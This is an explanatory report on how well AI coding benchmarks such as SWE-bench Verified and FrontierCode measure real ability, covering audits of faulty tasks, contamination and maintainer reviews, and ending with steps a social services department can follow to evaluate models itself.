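Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark developers support such inferences. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each. They found that:

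- About 22% of the articles did not define what the benchmark was meant to measure, and 48% of the definitions in the others were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- About 39% took at least some of their tasks from whatever datasets were easily available.
- Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

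Tasks chosen for a benchmark because they are convenient can have hidden peculiarities. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam-setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate, because most articles had only one main reviewer. When a second reviewer checked 46 of them, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside academic conferences, including some of the most influential coding tests.

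### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and must write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests, most of which come from the project's own solution. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers removed faulty tasks from an earlier one, and developers widely used it to advertise their models.

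OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In others, the tests checked for fixes to problems that the description left out.

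The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure further improvement.

The benchmark's problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers.

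Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. The difference shows how hard these faults are to find. OpenAI soon found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that it had recommended. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, while others had tests that rejected correct ones.

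### When maintainers read the code

An open-source project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code, and they may reject a fix that passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

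The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem.

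This is strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model resolves 60% of real problems. It is weaker evidence about what the models could achieve, because they had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models are much more capable.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to create 150 tasks. For each task, they listed the requirements, called blockers, that a change must meet before they would merge it. Other criteria, such as readability, affect the score but would not prevent a merge. A change that fails any blocker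 scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the available points.

In one task, the model had to replace a program's warning messages with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed a test of the program's behaviour. The maintainer had made consistent use of the function a condition of accepting the change, because a later change to the function could otherwise split the message in two.

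Software applies most of the criteria by running tests, checking that the model has not altered unrelated files, and checking that any tests the model wrote fail on the old code. A second language model judges style. The score is therefore a prediction of a maintainer's decision, made without a maintainer reading each change. The best way to check it would be to repeat METR's exercise and compare the scores with maintainers' blind decisions.

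Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, builds on this method with stricter criteria and larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The table shows how six models scored on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
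| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition also sells SWE-2, so it is grading its own product against competitors. It keeps the tasks private, which prevents models from learning the answers but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the tasks for faults. Cognition did publish a new version on which its own model dropped from third place to last, which is somewhat reassuring.

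### Whether a flawed benchmark can still rank models

A buyer may not care whether a model's true score is 45% or 55%, as long as the benchmark ranks the best model first. METR accepts that benchmarks can help people compare models. Salaudeen and colleagues say that when a new training method improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks too.

A benchmark with faults can still rank models correctly if the faults affect every model equally. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are impossible to solve without having seen the answers, and model A solves 80% of the other tasks while model B solves 70%. Their scores are 67% and 59%, which are both too low but in the right order. Now suppose model B has seen the answers to 50 of the impossible tasks. Its score rises to 69%, which ranks it above model A even though it is the worse model.

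FrontierCode supports both sides. If SWE-2 is left out, the other five models have the same order on both versions, although the gap between the first and last of them grows from 8 points to 21. But a department that had chosen SWE-2 for its third place on version 1.1 might regret it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows how much the choice of benchmark matters even for a comparison of two models:

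| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% |

The two models score about the same on the older version of Terminal-Bench, where both are close to full marks, but Fable 5.1 scores twice as high on the newer one. Small differences may also be due to chance. The main FrontierCode 1.1 score is based on 100 tasks, so a score near 50% could have a margin of error of up to 10 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but a gap of 0.1 points, like the one between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, is too small to show which model is better.

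Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much a model will help. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. That result is too old to show how today's models affect productivity, but it shows that AI can slow people down even when models score respectably on a benchmark. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites work by Meimandi and others that similarly found that evaluations of AI agents failed to support the productivity claims made for those agents.

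### Running an in-house evaluation

The social services department can run its own test in a few weeks:

1. **Write down the claim and the standard.** For example, the department might buy a model only if it makes serious errors in fewer files than staff do when they write the summaries.
2. **Make a shortlist.** Recent results from several benchmarks are good enough for choosing three or four candidates.
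3. **Draw a random sample of real files.** It should include the long and badly scanned ones. The department needs a secure way to process them and an agreement that the vendor will not train on them.
4. **Try to break the marking scheme.** FrontierCode's developers write a bad solution that might pass and a good but unusual one that might fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend testing a measure on known high, low and borderline examples. If a language model does the marking, staff should mark some of the same summaries and compare.
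5. **Test every model on the same files.** Staff-written summaries should be mixed in, and the markers should not know who or what wrote each one. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes, so without this comparison a model may look worse than it is.
6. **Count the files on which the models differ.** Suppose model A makes a serious error in 6 of 100 files and model B in 12, with three files in which both do. Only A fails on three files and only B on nine, a split at least this uneven that would occur about 15% of the time by chance. With 300 files and the same rates, it would occur about 0.4% of the time.
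7. **Read the errors.** A model that leaves out a date of birth may be safer than one that makes fewer mistakes but invents an allegation.
8. **Try the winner with a few teams.** The department can then measure whether social workers prepare faster and miss less. It should keep the sample private and rerun the test whenever the vendor changes the model.
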